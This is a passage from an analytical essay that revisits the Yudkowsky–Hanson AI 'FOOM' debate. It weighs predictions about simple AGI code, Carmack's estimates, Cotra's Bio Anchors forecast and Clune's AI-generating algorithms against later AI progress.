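AlphaGo Zero seemed to answer that question in Yudkowsky's favour. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) emphasised that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought the result bore this out. He also noted that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any of the self-improvement he had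 expected such progress to require.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, whereas the real world might contain many facts that people took centuries to gather and that no architecture could absorb quickly. He asked anyone who relied on this assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that his view had always allowed simple tools to make fast progress on narrow tasks. Computers already sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people could, using simple and fairly general methods. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool, but most real software combines many tools, and managing the resulting complexity is the main problem. *How Different AGI Software*, which he wrote for Overcoming Bias after an earlier advance in Go, made the related point that most of the value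 in innovation comes from many small improvements.

Hanson was right that a game that can be simulated perfectly is weak evidence about a whole economy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, adds that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, started by learning from human games. But Go turned out not to require human content, and Hanson's argument about complexity gave no reason to expect that.

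### Both sides claim the language models

Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had expected and generalised more widely. He said reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own position was. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise widely, but did not find one. Yudkowsky had predicted that a human-level AI would be able to work in many domains and that few insights were missing. Neither prediction implies a simple design, since rockets are complicated even though a few principles explain how they work.

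Language models are trained with short code on an enormous amount of data, which supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky's supporters can cite the code, because one kind of network learns law, chess and French without a separate design for each. Hanson's supporters can cite the data, which for Chinchilla were about 40 times as long as the weights. The reviewer notes that the report on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists more authors for its data section (18) than for its architecture section. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who credits part of the improvement in test scores to billions of dollars spent on experts' questions and worked answers.

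These claims concern different quantities, so both can be true. A better test of Yudkowsky's position would be whether a general model could reach the same level when trained on very little human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but no one has done the equivalent for general intellectual work.

People also count insights differently. The reviewer sided with Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that most of the difference came from computing power, and bet that within two or three years a very simple program would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with at most two real insights beyond GPT-3. The commenter argued that the first system to reach a given level is often full of workarounds, which people remove once they understand how it works. If so, counting the changes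 in a new model overstates how many were necessary.

Hanson did better than Yudkowsky at predicting how improvements would spread. He expected AI designs to converge on a few standard ones, as the designs of other technologies had, which would make improvements easy to share. Yudkowsky thought the designs would differ so much that each project's improvements would stay within that project. Most leading models are now transformers, and an improvement to transformers can help with text, speech and images. Learned knowledge is harder to transfer between models. Commenters pointed out that averaging the weights of two networks works when they share a starting point and early training, which separately built language models do not.

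### Tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, has made the most specific recent claim about the length of an AGI's code. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said the code would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, few enough for one person to write. He thought that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

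Carmack explained his reasoning in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. The core code for models such as GPT-3 was only thousands of lines long, not counting the frameworks it used, while the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime. He also argued from DNA, estimating that about 40 megabytes of the human genome describe the brain.

Carmack's DNA figure doesn't support such a short program. Forty megabytes is about 1.3 million lines of C at thirty characters a line. He added that DNA is "not tightly coded", which may be true, but we can't tell from the genome how much shorter a programmer could make it. His argument from existing models is better, since Karpathy has written a complete small language-model learner in 200 lines. One person could also write 30,000 lines in a little over seven years, at the 16 lines per working day that the English Resource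 Grammar's writers averaged.

Nielsen was less optimistic in 2015. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen extends the doubt about a thousand-line program to any easily described neural network. Nielsen approvingly tells a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who listened to optimists and sceptics argue about AI in the 1980s and suggested that some of the developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

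Nielsen's doubt about neural networks has held up less well than his doubt about code. A transformer is fairly easy to describe, and transformers now do much of what Nielsen was asking for. The thousand-line limit is harder to judge, because it depends on what we count as part of the program. If we count the weights, today's models are millions of times too long. If we count only the learner and leave out its libraries, a thousand lines might one day be enough, though training a large model efficiently now takes much more. Carmack's estimate of 30,000 lines could be right without contradicting Nielsen's, since it is over a thousand.

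### The genome in Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called *Bio Anchors*, forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes this as AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train such a system in several ways, called anchors, including one based on the genome. She then compared these estimates with how much computing people would be able to afford each year.

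According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the genome anchor assumes that the system needs as many parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights) as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and must do as much computation per second as a brain. The premise is that a compact set of inherited instructions is enough for intelligence if the machine runs them on a large scale.

GPT-2 had twice the genome anchor's number of weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had over 200 times that number a year later, yet neither was transformative. This doesn't refute the anchor, because both models did far less computation with each weight than the anchor requires. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate, the anchor requires about 1.3 million operations per weight per second. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token, or roughly ten per weight in the second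 a person takes to read three or four words. No leading model has resembled the system the anchor describes.

The anchor also had little influence on Cotra's forecast. She gave 65% of the weight to three anchors based on neural networks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which now looks late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

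Her main evidence came from image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.3. If effective computing has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude and grows *g*-fold each year, the number of years is

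$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}.$$

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Correct only the progress in algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Actual growth | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Starting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Most of the difference between the rows comes from algorithms, so ideas mattered more than she had assumed. But that doesn't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because a threefold gain in efficiency could come from one deep insight or a hundred small adjustments.

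### Generating an AGI or collecting skills

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two ways of building general AI. In the manual approach, researchers discover the necessary building blocks, such as memory, attention and curiosity, and then combine them. Clune lists dozens of possible blocks and warns that combining them might take a huge team years or decades, like the Apollo programme. The alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much of the design as possible. It would need to search for network architectures, learning rules and training environments.

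Clune argued that a simple process can produce a complicated mind, because Darwinian evolution did. He also pointed to the history of machine vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones, and expected learning algorithms themselves to be learned too. He concluded that an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first. Evolution's success shows that the approach can work, but he acknowledged that evolution had used "unfathomable amounts of computation", which may be more than researchers can obtain.

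So far, neither approach has gone as Clune described. Automated searches have found good image networks and, with DiscoRL, a strong learning rule. But people designed the transformer and most of the training methods for today's general models. They also avoided the huge assembly job that Clune feared, because a transformer mostly repeats one kind of layer. Clune expected the most important discoveries to come from generating learning environments automatically, but AI companies still pay people to build many of their environments.

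Others doubt that a general method exists. They see the human brain as a collection of narrow skills. It inherits circuits for recognising faces and finding its way, and builds new ones for chess or typing through practice. They think apparent general intelligence is a system for making specialised circuits, and that getting better at predicting one kind of thing helps little with predicting others. Hanson similarly said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He argued that even insects handle many small, messy problems that programs of the time could not.

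Today's models are evidence against the idea that builders have to supply each skill separately, since the same weights can be used to write software, prove theorems and draft letters. Those weights may still contain many specialised circuits, but the short procedure that trains a neural network can produce them all. Specialisation within the model is therefore little reason to think that the learner's code must be long. It is a stronger reason to expect the learner to need a lot of data, because if skills transfer poorly, it will need examples or practice for each one.

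### Feasibility, date, cost, team size and speed

Of the predictions drawn from simplicity, the prediction that AGI is feasible to build has held up best. General models with a fairly simple design now do a large share of human intellectual work, and Squark's forecast that nobody could design an AGI without copying the brain looks much weaker than it did. But these models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their success doesn't show that a simple learning algorithm would have been enough without it.

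People who believed that AGI needs little code did not agree on when it would arrive. Carmack gave a 60% chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 and 95% by 2050, while Yudkowsky said during the debate that nobody knew which decade it would be. Nielsen thought there was still a long way to go. Hanson considered AlphaGo an advance of about the size one should expect now and then, and said in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too late. Putting the actual growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model gives 2030, close to Carmack's guess, but the calculation uses trends in computing and makes no assumption about lines of code.

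Predictions that AGI would cost little have done badly. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Carmack raised $20 million for his company and expected sufficient hardware to be fairly commonly available within a decade. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a finding by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of this will pay for serving customers, so the total is not the price of training one model, but it far exceeds the price of a desktop computer.

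Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of computing to the limits of human researchers, who haven't found the efficient methods. He may be right, since a much more efficient algorithm could exist. The 2023 review points out that anyone who had relied on his view in 2008 would still have been very surprised by the following decade. One commenter defended him by noting that a laptop can run a capable language model once someone else has trained it. Others replied that such models were much weaker than the largest ones and that a mind must also be able to learn.

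Carmack said that one person could write the code for AGI, but that a team of researchers was more likely to succeed and he probably wouldn't get there first. Yudkowsky's institute had gone further and asked for donations in 2006 to build a self-improving AI itself. The leading models have come from companies with thousands of employees, who collect data, build computing clusters and run experiments as well as writing code. Carmack's own team had six people in 2025, according to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes their robot, which plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. In 2022 Carmack had called working with physical objects in real time an enormous handicap in trying to reach AGI. A small team may still find an important idea, but testing it can be slow even if the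 code is short.

Carmack and Yudkowsky both thought that only a handful of insights were missing, but they disagreed about how fast AI would then improve. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, while Carmack expected a gradual rise from animal-like to human-like behaviour. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had become much more capable without improving itself, which made it more plausible to him that AI might stay near human level for a while before any FOOM.

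In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that self-improvement had barely begun to affect progress. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, under human supervision. But they still had trouble with new ideas in Epoch AI's test. A missing insight may be short enough to write on the back of an envelope and still take many expensive experiments to find, so we can infer little from the number of insights left about how quickly an AI could find them.
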